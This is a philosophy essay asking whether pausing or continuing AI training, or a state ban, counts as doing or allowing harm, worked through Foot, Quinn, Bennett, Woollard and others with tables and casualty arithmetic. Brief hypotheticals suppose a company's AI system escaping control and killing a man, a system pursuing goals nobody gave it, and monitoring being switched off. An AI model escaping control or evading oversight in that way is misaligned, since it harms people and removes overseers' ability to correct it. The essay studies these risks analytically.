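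Other accounts do not require a forecast. Unruh's *A Hybrid Account of Harm* describes a temporal account, on which a person suffers a harm if and only if she is worse off than she was before. Ana was ill but alive before the pause and is now dead, so she has suffered a harm, provided that a dead person can be worse off than a living one. Suppose that Ben has been blind since birth and that the same advance would have given him sight in January 2031. The pause makes him wait another year, but he is no worse off than he was, so on this account he suffers no harm. That seems wrong to anyone who thinks the delay deprives him of something important.

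Elizabeth Harman and Seana Shiffrin hold non-comparative accounts. They identify harm with conditions that are bad in themselves, such as pain, disease or early death, whatever the person's condition was before or would otherwise have been. For Shiffrin, these conditions are bad because they put people's lives sharply at odds with their wills. Ana's illness and death are harms on these accounts, and Ben's blindness probably is too.

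That judgment doesn't depend on a forecast of AI progress, though calling a death "early" may still depend on a baseline. A death at 90 is not early in 2026, but it might be if AI let people live for centuries. Shiffrin also thinks that sparing people harm matters much more than giving them pure benefits. Delaying cures would then be more serious than delaying luxuries, even if both delays left people worse off than they would have been.

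The temporal and non-comparative accounts show only that Ana suffered a harm, and the obvious cause is her disease. On these accounts, the pause harmed her only if it caused her condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* points out that on most modern theories of causation, failing to water a plant causes its death. In that wide sense, the pause caused Ana's death. Some philosophers want a narrower sense of "cause" that excludes failures to prevent, but nobody has defined it clearly, and it seems to restate the distinction between doing and allowing.

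### Imagining the agent away

The philosopher Frances Kamm says that the baseline for distinguishing doing harm from allowing it is normally what would happen if the agent did not intervene. This baseline is hard to apply to an AI company. Stopping training could count as intervening because training is the company's normal business, but so could continuing, since training takes thousands of people and enormous amounts of electricity.

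On one definition of non-intervention, an agent merely allows a harm if it would have happened even if the agent had never existed. Shelly Kagan found a counterexample. A king's younger son squanders his inheritance and begs his elder brother, now king, for food. The new king refuses and the younger brother starves. The king clearly let him die, but if the king had never existed, the younger brother would have inherited the throne and had plenty to eat.

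A similar case could arise in the AI industry. Suppose a company stops training, and that if it had never existed, a more determined rival would have hired its researchers and cured Ana in time. This test implies that the company killed Ana by stopping work, which is absurd.

The test can also wrongly classify a killing as letting someone die. Frances Howard-Snyder imagines an SS officer, Franz, who tortures someone to death. If Franz had stayed at home with a sore throat, his colleague Hans would have done the same thing at the same time. The victim would have died anyway, but Franz still killed him. An AI company might likewise say that a rival would have built the same deadly system. That may be true, and it may affect what the company should do, but it does not turn killing into letting die.

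Woollard's survey *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* traces such mistakes to the assumption that an agent who does or allows harm must make the difference to whether it happens. Franz killed his victim without making that difference, and on the counterfactual account of harm he did not even leave him worse off. So answering one of the two questions does not answer the other.

### A company that stops training

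Philippa Foot's theory starts from the cause of death rather than the agent's absence. In *Killing and Letting Die*, she observes that we think of a death as the result of a particular sequence of events, the kind a coroner identifies. A person does harm by starting a fatal sequence or keeping it going when it would otherwise have stopped, and allows harm by letting it run its course. Ana died of a disease that the company neither caused nor made worse, so the company let her die by stopping its training.

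Foot illustrates the moral importance of the difference between doing harm and allowing it with two rescues. In the first, rescuers in a jeep are hurrying to save five people from the tide, so they leave behind one man who needs help elsewhere. In the second, one man is trapped on the narrow road, and they can reach the five only by driving over him. She thinks they may leave the first man to die but may not run over the second. A company that pauses to make its systems safe leaves patients behind, as the rescuers leave the first man. If it races towards a cure with an unsafe system, it is more like a driver speeding down a dark road where someone may be lying.

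A company can stop training by acting, as when an engineer ends a run, or by not acting, as when nobody starts the next one. Foot would see no important difference between the two. She remarks that a respirator someone had to turn on each morning would raise the same moral problems as the respirators we have now.

Most people who will die because of a pause are not in danger when it begins. Warren Quinn raised a similar difficulty for Foot with the example of a man who refuels his elderly neighbour's furnace every day. One day he rushes off to save some friends instead, and the neighbour dies of cold. The man let his neighbour die, although no fatal sequence was under way when he left. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* replies that the sequence need only be independent of the agent, whenever it begins. This seems right, but "independent" still needs explaining, since the neighbour's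 survival depended on the man.

In Quinn's own theory, an agent does harm if their most direct contribution to it is an action, and allows harm if that contribution is an inaction. *Actions, intentions, and consequences* (Quinn, 1989) argues that harmful action is harder to justify than harmful inaction. The engineer's command explains why the company never supplied a cure, but only the missing cure explains why Ana died, so the company's most direct contribution is an inaction.

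Ownership gives another reason for the same answer. In *If This Is My Body*, Woollard (2013) imagines a boulder rolling towards Victor, who is trapped. A parked car would stop the boulder, but Bob drives it away to reach a hospital after a snake bites him. Bob merely allows Victor's death if the car is his own, but he does harm if it is Victor's, because he then takes away protection that belonged to his victim. An AI company's computers and unfinished models are like Bob's own car, so a company that pauses its work on them merely allows harm. Woollard thinks that nothing would truly belong to people if they had to let others use it whenever that produced more good.

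She adds that a donor may have to give notice before ending payments that poor villagers have come to rely on, even though ending them only allows harm. A company might owe hospitals similar notice before shutting down an AI system they already use, but nobody can rely in the same way on a model that is still in training.

Jonathan Bennett's theory can give a different answer. In *Negation and Abstention*, Bennett considers every way an agent could have moved at a given moment. The agent made the harm happen if only a small proportion of those movements would have led to it, and allowed it if nearly all of them would have. In Bennett's example, a vehicle is rolling towards a cliff. Someone who fails to put a rock in its path allows it to fall, since nearly anything else he might do would have the same result. Someone who kicks away a rock that would have stopped it makes it fall.

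In 2026 people still have to do many specific things to build an advanced model. Nearly all the ways a company's staff could move would produce no cure, so a company that stops is like the person who fails to move the rock. But suppose that AI systems come to do the research themselves and will cure Ana if left alone. Nearly all the ways the staff could move would then let her live, and only a few, such as typing the command to stop, would lead to her death. On Bennett's theory, stopping would now be doing harm, and a pause would count as killing, even though automated research is one of the main reasons people want a pause.

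Foot and Woollard have the better answer. Ana's disease still kills her, and the machines still belong to the company. It is hard to believe that a company owes patients more of its work just because it has automated that work. Even Bennett would not blame the company more, because he thinks the difference between making and allowing has no moral importance of its own.

OpenAI paused some of its work in August 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, while staff attacked and strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. The company also kept its largest planned run on hold while it did smaller ones to test its safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that neither company was stopping altogether, and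 that Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause.

Suppose the work OpenAI interrupted would have led to a cure for a disease that kills 1,000 people a day. A two-week delay would then leave 14,000 people worse off, though the number might be zero if Anthropic found the same cure first. On Foot's, Quinn's and Woollard's theories, OpenAI merely allowed these deaths, however many there were. Bennett might disagree about any training run that would have finished without further action by OpenAI's staff, but he would agree about a run that nobody had started.

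### A company that continues

Now suppose the company does not stop, and in 2030 its system escapes control and kills a man called Carl. The company started the sequence that killed him, so on Foot's theory it did harm, even if it meant well or thought a disaster unlikely. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a driver who unknowingly runs someone over has still killed them, and so has a poisoner whose poison had a 20% chance of failing.

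Automation complicates this case too. If the system trains and operates itself, the staff may do nothing relevant in the weeks before Carl's death. Nearly everything they could do then would leave the system running, so on Bennett's theory they merely allow the death during those weeks, though they may have done harm earlier by launching the system. The theory also gives an odd result if a rival's system would have killed Carl anyway, for the same reason that the existence test did in the case of Franz's colleague.

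Quinn answers the problem of automation with the case of a passenger who could stop a train before it hits someone on the tracks but doesn't, because he wants to reach his destination. Quinn thinks the passenger kills that person even though he does nothing, because he lets the train keep going for his own purposes. A company that leaves its AI agents running because it wants their results is in much the same position.

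Another comparison is a woman who poisoned a teapot this morning and can still warn the person who will drink from it this afternoon. If she says nothing, she lets her earlier act become a killing. The philosopher Jason Hanna thinks her silence would be worse than ordinary letting die, because she should warn her one victim even if she could save five strangers from drowning instead. Similarly, a company that has launched a dangerous system has a stronger duty to stop it than a bystander does.

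A company also can't excuse itself by saying that it only removed a safeguard it owned. Woollard considers a gun in which pulling the trigger releases a catch that holds back a spring. The catch is a barrier that belongs to the shooter, so her rule about Bob's car seems to imply that the shooter only allows his victim to die. She replies that the catch is part of the threat, because without it the spring would have no force. A company that switched off the monitoring on its own dangerous system would likewise be doing harm, since it created the danger that the monitoring guarded against.

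If a criminal used the company's model to build a weapon, it would be less clear whether the company did harm or allowed it. Woollard notes that we don't usually say a person did harm when their action led to it only through someone else's independent choice. But she thinks Elizabeth I killed Mary, Queen of Scots, because the executioner was obeying an order. An AI agent that follows instructions resembles the executioner. A system that pursues goals nobody gave it is harder to classify, but it would be strange if a company could reduce its responsibility by losing control of its own machine.

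### A state that leaves AI alone or forbids training

If the state could have forbidden the training that led to Carl's death and didn't, it let him die. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Foot (1967) calls this kind of allowing "forbearing to prevent". One of her examples is a person who could warn someone about a trap but lets him walk into it.

Letting someone die can still be very wrong. In an example by James Rachels, a man finds his young cousin drowning in a bath and watches him die. Rachels argued that this is as bad as pushing the boy under. Foot agrees about this case, but only because we have a special duty to look after children. Governments have a special duty to protect their citizens, so a state may be gravely at fault for Carl's death without having killed him.

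The state's motive may matter too. If it wanted the dangerous system in order to beat a rival country, and would have objected to anyone else trying to stop the system, it would resemble Quinn's passenger, though a company, unlike a train, makes its own decisions. The comparison would fail if the state had only been slow to act.

The hardest of the four cases is the one where a state forbids training. The state did not give Ana her disease, but it is not merely withholding its own help either. Kamm notes that when an agent lets someone die, the victim loses only life she would have had with that agent's help. This is true of Ana when the company stops, but when the state forbids training, she loses life she would have had with the company's help.

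The state also cannot say that the companies were the ones who stopped, since they were obeying its orders, as the executioner does. Quinn would probably classify the ban as doing harm, because the state's most direct contribution is to make a law and threaten to punish anyone who breaks it.

On the usual reading of Foot, the ban only allows harm. She treats removing an obstacle to a harmful sequence as "enabling", which is a form of allowing, and the cure would have been an obstacle to Ana's disease. But she also says that a person does harm by keeping a sequence going when it would otherwise have stopped, and Ana's disease would otherwise have stopped in January 2031. According to the encyclopedia, Woollard complains that Foot never explains how to tell enabling a sequence from keeping it going. If the ban counts as keeping the disease going, the classification does depend on a forecast,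 because the disease would have stopped only if AI had been about to cure it.

On Woollard's theory, the answer depends on whom the company's work is for. In a note, she treats a third party's property as the victim's if the owner intends the victim to use it. Banning a model that a company was building to treat Ana's disease might therefore do harm to her, whereas banning a general model not meant for particular patients would only allow her death. This extension of Woollard's theory is uncertain because the cure does not exist yet, unlike the car that already stands in the boulder's path.

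On Bennett's theory, legislators who pass a new ban do harm, because they have to do something quite specific to pass it. If the ban were already in force and would continue unless they repealed it, nearly anything they did would leave it in place, and they would only be allowing Ana's death. Whether they do harm or allow it therefore depends on the legal default, which need not match any forecast about AI.

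Philosophers disagree about whether people who remove a barrier to harm do harm or allow it. Some say they always do harm, others say they always allow it, and a third group puts removals in a category of their own. McMahan (1993), in *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid*, takes a middle view. He thinks that a person who removes a barrier allows harm only if he provided it himself and it either still needed his help or had not yet begun to work. A firefighter may therefore move his own net to save more people, but a victim's enemy who takes the net away does harm. Under this rule, a company that abandons its own unfinished cure clearly allows harm. The state did not provide the cure, and it remains an open question whether its ban is more like blocking a rescuer or withdrawing aid.

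### The four acts compared

The table below shows whether the person who dies is worse off than under each of the three baselines for AI development. It assumes that only one company could build either the cure or the deadly system in time, and that at the 2026 pace the deadly system would not have existed during Carl's life. The last column shows how most of the theories classify the act.

| Act | Compared with no further development | Compared with the 2026 pace | Compared with development without a pause | Doing or allowing |
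|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company stops, Ana dies | Not worse off | Not worse off | Worse off | Allowing |
| Company continues, its system kills Carl | Worse off | Worse off | Not worse off | Doing |
| State forbids training, Ana dies | Not worse off | Not worse off | Worse off | Disputed |
| State leaves AI alone, the system kills Carl | Worse off | Worse off | Not worse off | Allowing |

In every row, changing the baseline changes whether the victim is worse off, but the last column stays the same. The second row shows how misleading a baseline can be. Carl is no worse off than if development had continued without a pause, because it did continue. But a company can't use its own plans as the baseline when the question is whether carrying them out harms people.

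The counterfactual account of harm avoids this mistake because it compares each act with what would have happened without it. If the company had stopped, Carl would have lived, so continuing harmed him. On this account, all four acts leave someone worse off. Anyone who uses it to argue that a pause harms patients must therefore accept that failing to pause harms people like Carl.

The next table separates the theories.

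| Theory | Company stops | Company continues | State forbids training | State leaves AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foot | Allows | Does | Allows, on the usual reading | Allows |
| Bennett | Allows, unless the work would continue by itself | Does, unless the system runs by itself or a rival's would have killed the same people | Does, if the ban is new | Allows |
| Quinn | Allows | Does | Probably does | Allows, unless perhaps the state wants the system for its own ends |
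| Woollard | Allows | Does | Depends on whom the work is for | Allows |

Whether a ban is justified can depend on whether it does harm or allows it. Suppose a pause would let 100,000 patients die, while continuing carries a small risk of disaster, equivalent to 150,000 expected deaths. If all deaths count equally, the company should stop, and the state should make it stop if it doesn't.

Now suppose that a death one causes counts twice as much as a death one allows. The company then has an even stronger reason to stop, because continuing counts as 300,000 deaths and stopping counts as 100,000. For the state, leaving AI alone still counts as 150,000. A ban counts as 100,000 if it only allows the patients' deaths, so it is worthwhile. If the ban causes those deaths, it counts as 200,000 and is not worthwhile, so the company ought to stop but the state ought not to force it to. Quinn and Foot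 think in terms of rights and duties and would reject a single multiplier, but they too think it takes more to justify doing harm than allowing it.

The choice of baseline therefore strongly affects whether a patient counts as harmed, and the counterfactual trajectory also determines how many patients there are. The baseline has little effect on whether a company that stops its own training does harm or allows it. Only Bennett's theory and the test of imagining the agent away make stopping look like killing, and only in unusual circumstances. The theories of Foot, Quinn and Woollard rely respectively on where the disease came from, the company's most direct contribution and who owns its machines, none of which depends on how fast AI would have improved.

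Those theories may still rely on another kind of baseline. *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, a review of Woollard's later book, questions her appeal to "normal presuppositions". Such presuppositions can change, and if everyone came to treat steady medical progress from AI as normal, a company that stopped might seem less like someone declining to help.

On one reading of Foot, a forecast helps determine whether a ban does harm or allows it. Otherwise, the answer depends on the legal default, the purpose of the company's work and the theory one accepts. A government could therefore have a perfect forecast of how many more patients would die under its ban and still might not know whether it would be killing them or letting them die.

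## Whether any baseline can be defended as the right one

A pause leaves Ana worse off than uninterrupted development would have, but no worse off than if AI had stayed as it is today. If one comparison were the right one, people could settle whether the pause harmed her. Philosophers and lawyers have proposed three baselines that might not be arbitrary: what would happen if the agent did nothing, what people expected to happen, and what people are entitled to. Others think comparing the options with each other is enough, without any baseline.

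### What would happen if the agent did nothing

Most people use this baseline in daily life. Someone who spends the day in bed has usually harmed nobody, however many people died elsewhere. The baseline also limits responsibility, since a company that has never worked on medicine is not to blame for every death a medicine might have prevented.

It is much harder to say what a state would be doing if it did nothing about AI. Governments tax data centres, restrict chip exports, approve power stations and pay for research. They also enforce the contracts and property rights that AI companies depend on, so the police would remove protesters who occupied a data centre. A government that "leaves AI alone" still does most of these things.

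The legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule (2005), in *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?*, argue that governments never merely fail to act, because they always have to choose among policies. If each execution deters about 18 murders, as they assume for the sake of argument, a state without the death penalty has chosen laws under which more people die. Similarly, they say, a court that rejects a homeowner's complaint about a factory's smoke has given the factory a right to pollute. By this reasoning, a state with no law against dangerous AI training runs has given companies a right to endanger people.

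Sunstein had made a similar argument in "Lochner's Legacy" (1987). In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that limited bakers to 60 hours of work a week. Sunstein argued that the judges of that period treated the existing rules of property and contract as natural, so they saw a law to protect workers as interference and the lack of one as neutral. But courts had made those existing rules. David Bernstein's *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy* disputes this account of the judges' thinking, and Sunstein has accepted that his article was not a work of legal history, but his point about neutrality does not depend on what the judges thought.

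The same point applies to the law on AI. Some rule has to settle who pays when an AI system damages a stranger's computers. Making developers pay for everything might slow AI more than a 60-day waiting period would, and letting them pay nothing might speed it up. Both rules are interventions, so the present law deserves no special trust just because it already exists. Bostrom and Ord concluded much the same about the present value of a quantity. Sunstein's argument doesn't show that any new law would be better.

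Adam Omar Hosein (2014), in *Doing, Allowing, and the State*, accepts that states are always acting but denies that this erases the difference between doing and allowing harm. A driver who has accidentally mounted the pavement must steer away to avoid hitting a pedestrian, but hitting the pedestrian would still be killing. Similarly, a state may need courts, inspectors and a large budget to avoid jailing innocent people, but jailing them is still something it does. Nor does a state kill everyone who would have lived under a different package of laws. In Hosein's view, a murder is normally the murderer's responsibility, unless the state encouraged or equipped him, as Sudan's government did when it armed the Janjaweed militia in Darfur.

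This reply is convincing, but accepting it means giving up inaction as the baseline. If a driver can kill by failing to steer, something other than inaction has to mark the boundary. Hosein's point about accomplices still helps with AI. A state that merely hasn't forbidden a dangerous training run is in a different position from one that paid for the chips, hurried through the power supply and shielded the company from lawsuits.

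Hosein also considers a harder argument. If a man is coming at you with a baseball bat and someone ties your hands, that person shares the blame for your broken legs. By the same reasoning, a state that forbids people to enforce their own rights shares the blame for harms they could otherwise have prevented. A citizen who believes that an AI system is about to kill her, for example, is not allowed to break into the building and switch it off. Hosein replies that such restrictions are fair because everyone is safer when the state enforces the rules, so people who suffer as a result have not been wronged. His reply is persuasive for burglary, where the police offer some protection in return, but less so for a danger that the state has made no attempt to control.

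### What people expected to happen

The expected course of events is the natural baseline for measuring what a decision changes. People also plan around it. A hospital that puts off building a new ward because it expects a cure has a real complaint if someone delays the cure.

Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969) relies partly on expectations to distinguish threats from offers. On his account, a threat makes the consequences of a person's choice worse than they would have been in the normal and expected course of events, and an offer makes them better. In one of his examples, a dealer who regularly sells drugs to an addict announces that he will now supply them only if the addict beats somebody up. The addict expected to buy the drugs as usual, so this is a threat, even if the dealer ought not to be selling drugs at all.

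But Nozick saw that "expected" can mean either "predicted" or "morally required". He imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every day and one evening proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does some task. This is an offer compared with what the slave can predict, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave. Anyone who uses only the predicted baseline gives the owner credit for withholding a beating he should not be giving anyway.

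AI companies could benefit in the same way. A company that planned 10 large training runs could announce 20 and then agree to stop at 15. That is a quarter fewer than it announced but 50% more than it planned. In a race, every company can also argue that its next model is part of the expected course, so continuing leaves nobody worse off than expected. If this argument were right for every company, they could together build something lethal without any of them having done harm.

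A regulator could stop companies from inflating their plans by setting the forecast before they knew anyone would use it, but somebody would still have to pick the date. If Amodei is right about the jump in the summer of 2026, a forecast made that April would have shown much slower progress than one made in October, so a rule might look like a slowdown compared with the October forecast but not the April one.

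Nozick tentatively suggested that when the two meanings of "expected" diverge, we should use whichever course the recipient of the proposal would prefer. The slave would prefer not to be beaten and the addict would prefer his usual supply, so both face threats. With AI, different people would prefer different courses. Ana would prefer the predicted one, in which the cure arrives in time. Carl, whom the runaway system kills, would prefer the one in which nobody exposes him to it. By Nozick's rule, a pause makes Ana worse off than her baseline and continuing makes Carl worse off than his. Nozick was writing about proposals made to one person, and his rule doesn't settle whose baseline to use.

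### What people are entitled to

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer developed the moral side of Nozick's account in *Coercion* (1987). On his view, a proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave a person worse off than they have a right to be. He compared two doctors who each tell a patient that they will treat him only if he pays $100. The first is in private practice and the price is fair, so she is making an offer. The second works for a public health service that owes the patient free treatment, so she is making a threat. The cases differ only in what the patient was already entitled to.

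This baseline has an advantage over a forecast, because nobody can improve their position by announcing bigger plans. It also fits the intuition that a stranger who keeps his £1,000 has not harmed you. To apply it to AI, we would need to know whether Ana has a claim to the cure and whether Carl has a claim not to be put at risk.

If Ana's taxes helped to pay for the research and the state has a duty to protect her life, perhaps the state owes her the results. But this argument must also establish when she is entitled to them. If she is entitled to a cure in January 2031, why not in 2030, which a larger research budget might have achieved? The obvious answer is that the cure was due to arrive in 2031, but that answer relies on the forecast that entitlements were supposed to replace.

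Ana has a better case for a more modest claim, that nobody should stop a willing company from helping her. This could hold even if the company owed her nothing, and it would explain why a state ban seems more troubling than a company's own decision to stop. But the claim has limits, just as a willing surgeon may not use a machine that might explode and kill the people next door, however badly the patient needs the operation.

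Carl's claim is more familiar, since almost everyone accepts that people have a right not to be killed by a stranger's machine. A right against every risk would forbid even driving, so the claim must depend on how large the risk is and perhaps on who gains from it. Hosein thinks a state may fairly expose everyone to some risk to provide an essential benefit that everyone shares. A supporter of fast AI could extend this to AI development, but would have to show that the benefits would reach everyone and explain why a private company may impose the risk on people who never agreed to it.

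If the danger is serious, then, Carl's claim seems firmer than a claim to a medicine that does not exist yet. That conclusion favours a pause, and opponents of a pause will say that the reasoning is circular. To judge whether a pause wrongs Ana, we compared what happened to her with what she was entitled to, and decided that she was entitled to little. But whether she was entitled to the cure is most of what we wanted to know. G. A. Cohen raised a related objection to definitions of freedom that depend on rights. He pointed out that, on such a definition, a justly imprisoned murderer has not lost any freedom.

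People can avoid this circularity when they can establish an entitlement without first deciding who harmed whom. A hospital can point to a contract if a company has agreed to run its diagnostic system until 2030, and patients in a drug trial can point to the researchers' promise of continued treatment. In these cases the baseline gives us information we didn't already have. But no contract or promise covers a cure that AI might discover in 2031, so two people who disagree about the pause will probably also disagree about whether anyone is entitled to the cure.

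### Comparing the options with each other

Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, argued that the problem of harm is "of a reciprocal nature", because restraining a factory whose smoke bothers its neighbours harms the factory's owner. He thought lawyers and economists should ask how to avoid the more serious harm instead of how to restrain the factory. The Fraser Institute's *Resolving Disputes* (2023) illustrates his view with a river that serves a paper mill, a water treatment plant, kayakers and people fishing. Letting the mill dirty the water harms the other users, but stopping it harms the mill and its customers.

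The US Supreme Court faced a conflict like this in 1928. Red cedar trees in Virginia carried a fungus that did them little damage but ruined nearby apple orchards, and the state ordered owners to cut the cedars down. The court upheld the law, reasoning that doing nothing while the fungus damaged the apple trees would also have been a choice by the state.

Coase is best known for the idea that if bargaining cost nothing, people would reach the same efficient arrangement whoever held the legal right. For example, neighbours who minded a factory's smoke enough would pay it to stop. *Understanding the Problem of Social Cost* points out that economists were more interested in the early sections of Coase's article, which cover only seven and a half of its 44 pages, than in the later ones, where he compared how real institutions perform when bargaining is costly. Bargaining over AI is an extreme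 case, because eight billion people can't negotiate with a handful of companies over a risk of extinction, and patients can't pay everyone else to accept one. The legal rule will therefore largely determine what happens, and Coase would have people judge that rule by its results.

Bostrom takes a similar approach to AI. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he argues that humanity is choosing "between different risky trajectories", not "between a risk-free baseline and a risky AI venture". Without superintelligence, people will keep dying of disease and old age, and other powerful technologies may threaten civilisation. Developing it would expose people to new dangers but might let them escape many of the old ones. In reply to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Bostrom says one could equally maintain that everyone dies if nobody builds it.

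The arithmetic of a direct comparison is simple. Let *V*(pause) and *V*(continue) be the values of the two options, and let *b* be the value of any baseline. Then

(*V*(pause) − *b*) − (*V*(continue) − *b*) = *V*(pause) − *V*(continue)

The baseline cancels out when the two options are compared. In the earlier example, a pause lets 100,000 patients die and continuing causes 150,000 expected deaths. Against a baseline where nobody dies, the pause loses 100,000 lives and continuing loses 150,000. Against a baseline where all 250,000 die, the pause saves 150,000 and continuing saves 100,000. The pause is better by 50,000 lives either way. The choice of baseline matters only if people give losses extra weight or care who caused the deaths.

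People who compare options directly still have to forecast what would happen under each one, and they have to compare the right options. Bostrom compares developing superintelligence with forgoing it, and he attributes 170,000 deaths a day to forgoing it. A two-year pause is a third option. The deaths attributable to it are those that superintelligence would have prevented during the delay, which is at most 170,000 a day, and fewer if a rival carries on or some deaths are unpreventable.

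The deeper objection is about how the deaths come about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who judge acts only by their consequences think doing harm is no worse than allowing it, and almost all of their opponents disagree. Coase's idea that harm is reciprocal shows why. A policeman who stops a mugging leaves the mugger poorer, so in Coase's sense there is harm on both sides, but hardly anyone thinks the mugger's loss should count. In Foot's example, rescuers may not drive over one man to reach five, although five deaths are worse than one.

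Hosein's explanation is that killing someone is a worse way to treat them than failing to save them, even when the killer is a state. Sunstein and Vermeule reply that a state has a special responsibility to protect its citizens, which makes failing to protect them as serious as killing them. Hosein answers that a bodyguard fails in her duty if she lets someone punch her employer, but also if she punches him herself. A duty to protect people therefore strengthens the case against harming them as much as the case for helping them, and doesn't change the balance between the two.

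The blog post *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?* objects that the difference between doing and allowing harm does not matter, in the right way, to the people who might be harmed. Suppose a million people don't know whether they will be like Ana or like Carl. A pause would let 100 of them die, and continuing would kill 150. Each of them would presumably choose the pause, and would choose to continue if the numbers were reversed, without asking who would be letting them die and who would be killing them.

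This argument is powerful when everyone faces both risks, but people don't face them equally. An 80-year-old with heart disease has much more to gain from fast AI than a healthy child, who has many more years to lose. If the child dies because of a gamble that mainly benefited other people, her parents can reasonably complain that somebody did this to her, even if total deaths fell.

People who believe in constraints on doing harm can agree with Bostrom that both trajectories are risky. They will add that disease causes most of the deaths on one, while a company's own machine would cause the catastrophe on the other. They also compare options, but they count who causes the harm as part of each option.

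### Whether the distinction is loss aversion in disguise

If people see a difference between killing and letting die only because of where they set their reference point, the constraint loses much of its support. The philosopher Tamara Horowitz argued for something close to this in *Philosophical intuitions and psychological theory* (1998). She used prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose, which includes loss aversion.

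Horowitz was arguing against Quinn, who had used Foot's two rescues to argue that the distinction between killing and failing to save matters morally. In the first rescue, we say that the rescuers "fail to save" the lone man. That wording suggests a baseline in which he dies, so leaving him counts only as a missed gain. In the second, we say that they would "kill" him, which suggests a baseline in which he lives, so his death counts as a loss. The loss feels bigger than the missed gain, and we conclude that killing is worse. If prospect theory explains this reaction, Horowitz argued, then Quinn was wrong to treat it as a moral judgment.

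On this view, people disagree about whether a pause kills patients because they start from different baselines. Someone who takes the coming cure for granted pictures Ana alive in 2032 and sees the pause as taking her life, while someone who starts from today's medicine pictures her dying in 2031 and sees the pause as failing to save her. Neither knows anything about the pause that the other doesn't, so they should drop both descriptions and compare the options.

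Kamm (1998), in *Moral Intuitions, Cognitive Psychology, and the Harming-Versus-Not-Aiding Distinction*, questioned whether findings like Kahneman and Tversky's bear on moral theory in this way. Colombo (2018), in *Doing, Allowing, Gains, and Losses*, sets out two replies from a later version of Kamm's argument. The first is that losses and gains describe how people end up, whereas doing and allowing describe how an agent got them there. The second is that the disease experiment compares failing to prevent a loss with failing to provide a gain, not killing with letting die. The agent imposes nothing on anyone in either version of the experiment.

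Examples from AI support Kamm here. If the state destroyed a finished treatment on its way to Ben, who has been blind since birth, Ben would only miss a gain, but the state would have done something to him. If a company stood by while a rival's system killed Carl, Carl would lose his life, but the company would only have allowed his death. So the distinction between doing and allowing harm is not the same as the distinction between causing a loss and withholding a gain.

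Horowitz could accept this and still suspect that the distinction gets its moral force from loss aversion. Testing this would require pairs of cases that differ only in whether the agent does the harm or allows it, and Colombo notes that such pairs are hard to construct. The story of John and the salad dressing comes close. Lendl falls ill in both endings, so the minority who judged John more harshly for recommending the dressing seem to care about more than the loss. But in the second ending Lendl is already ordering the dressing, so a subject might think of him as ill from that moment.

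Kamm's second reply is that people can see past misleading wording if they think carefully. Once they notice that the disease, not the programmes, kills the 600, they should see that either programme only allows deaths. Colombo finds this reply less convincing. Kamm's conclusion that the programmes only allow deaths relies on her own definition of doing harm as intruding on someone's body or possessions. Philosophers usually build such definitions from intuitions about cases, so they can't use the definitions to decide which intuitions to trust.

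Colombo explains the disease experiment differently from Kahneman and Tversky. When people are told that "400 people will die" under a programme, they may feel that choosing it would mean killing those 400, so they gamble instead. When they are told that "200 people will be saved", they may feel that they would be rescuing 200 and merely letting the rest die. On this explanation, the baseline affects whether people see the deaths as killing or letting die, and that affects their choice. The experimental results fit both explanations equally well, so they can't show which is correct.

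She expects wording to have this effect mainly in borderline cases, where people look for clues about which familiar case theirs resembles. If she is right, people will agree that a company whose own system kills Carl has done harm, however anyone phrases it. A state ban is a borderline case, so phrasing should matter. The same law could be described as "the government blocked the cure" or "the government did not permit the research."

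van Roojen (1999), in *Reflective moral equilibrium and psychological theory*, replied that Horowitz misunderstands the role of reflection in moral thinking. Philosophers don't simply record their first reactions and build a theory to fit them. They ask whether the feature they reacted to seems important once they have noticed it, and revise the reaction or the principle if it doesn't. Prospect theory might explain why a person first felt that killing was worse. It would not follow that the person was wrong to go on believing it after thinking the matter through.

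Whether any baseline can be defended as the right one depends on how well reflection works. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman found in 2012 that the order in which professional philosophers read familiar moral dilemmas changed their judgments as much as it changed other people's. *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* continues that work and reaches the conclusion in its title. Van Roojen is right that explaining an intuition doesn't refute it, but given these results, thinking hard about one description of a pause is a poor safeguard against bias. It would be better to consider the same pause under several descriptions and see which judgments stay the same.

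If Horowitz is right, the merits of a pause depend entirely on forecasts and on how much people value the results. Kamm's view implies that a company that stops its own work on a cure allows patients to die but doesn't kill them, even if everyone has come to expect the cure. Van Roojen's view leaves both conclusions open until people have examined their reactions.

### A check for arguments about a pause

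No baseline works for every case, but people can check whether their argument depends on the choice by labeling the pause "killing" or "letting die" under each baseline. If the label is the same every time, they can rely on it; otherwise, they should not rest their argument on either label. The table shows this check for two kinds of pause that delay a cure.

| Baseline | A company pauses its own training | A state passes a law that orders a pause |
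|---|---|---|
| The agent does nothing | Allowing | Doing |
| AI continues as expected | Doing | Doing |
| Patients have no claim to future cures | Allowing | Allowing |
| Patients have a claim to accept willing help | Allowing | Doing |
| Patients have a claim to the cure itself | Doing | Doing |

Strictly, neither "killing" nor "letting die" passes, but two of the baselines have serious faults. A company's own plans are a bad measure of whether it does harm, and a claim to the cure itself needs a date, which has to come from a forecast. Anyone who drops those two baselines can say that a company pausing its own training only allows deaths. The state's order still gets different labels under the remaining three, so it is not obviously killing or obviously letting die.

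If deaths one causes count double, as before, the disputed label changes the decision only when continuing would lead to between 100,000 and 200,000 expected deaths. The state's order counts as 100,000 deaths under one label and 200,000 under the other, while deaths that follow from leaving AI alone count once. If continuing would lead to more than 200,000 expected deaths, the state should order the pause under either label. If it would lead to fewer than 100,000, the state should not order it under either.

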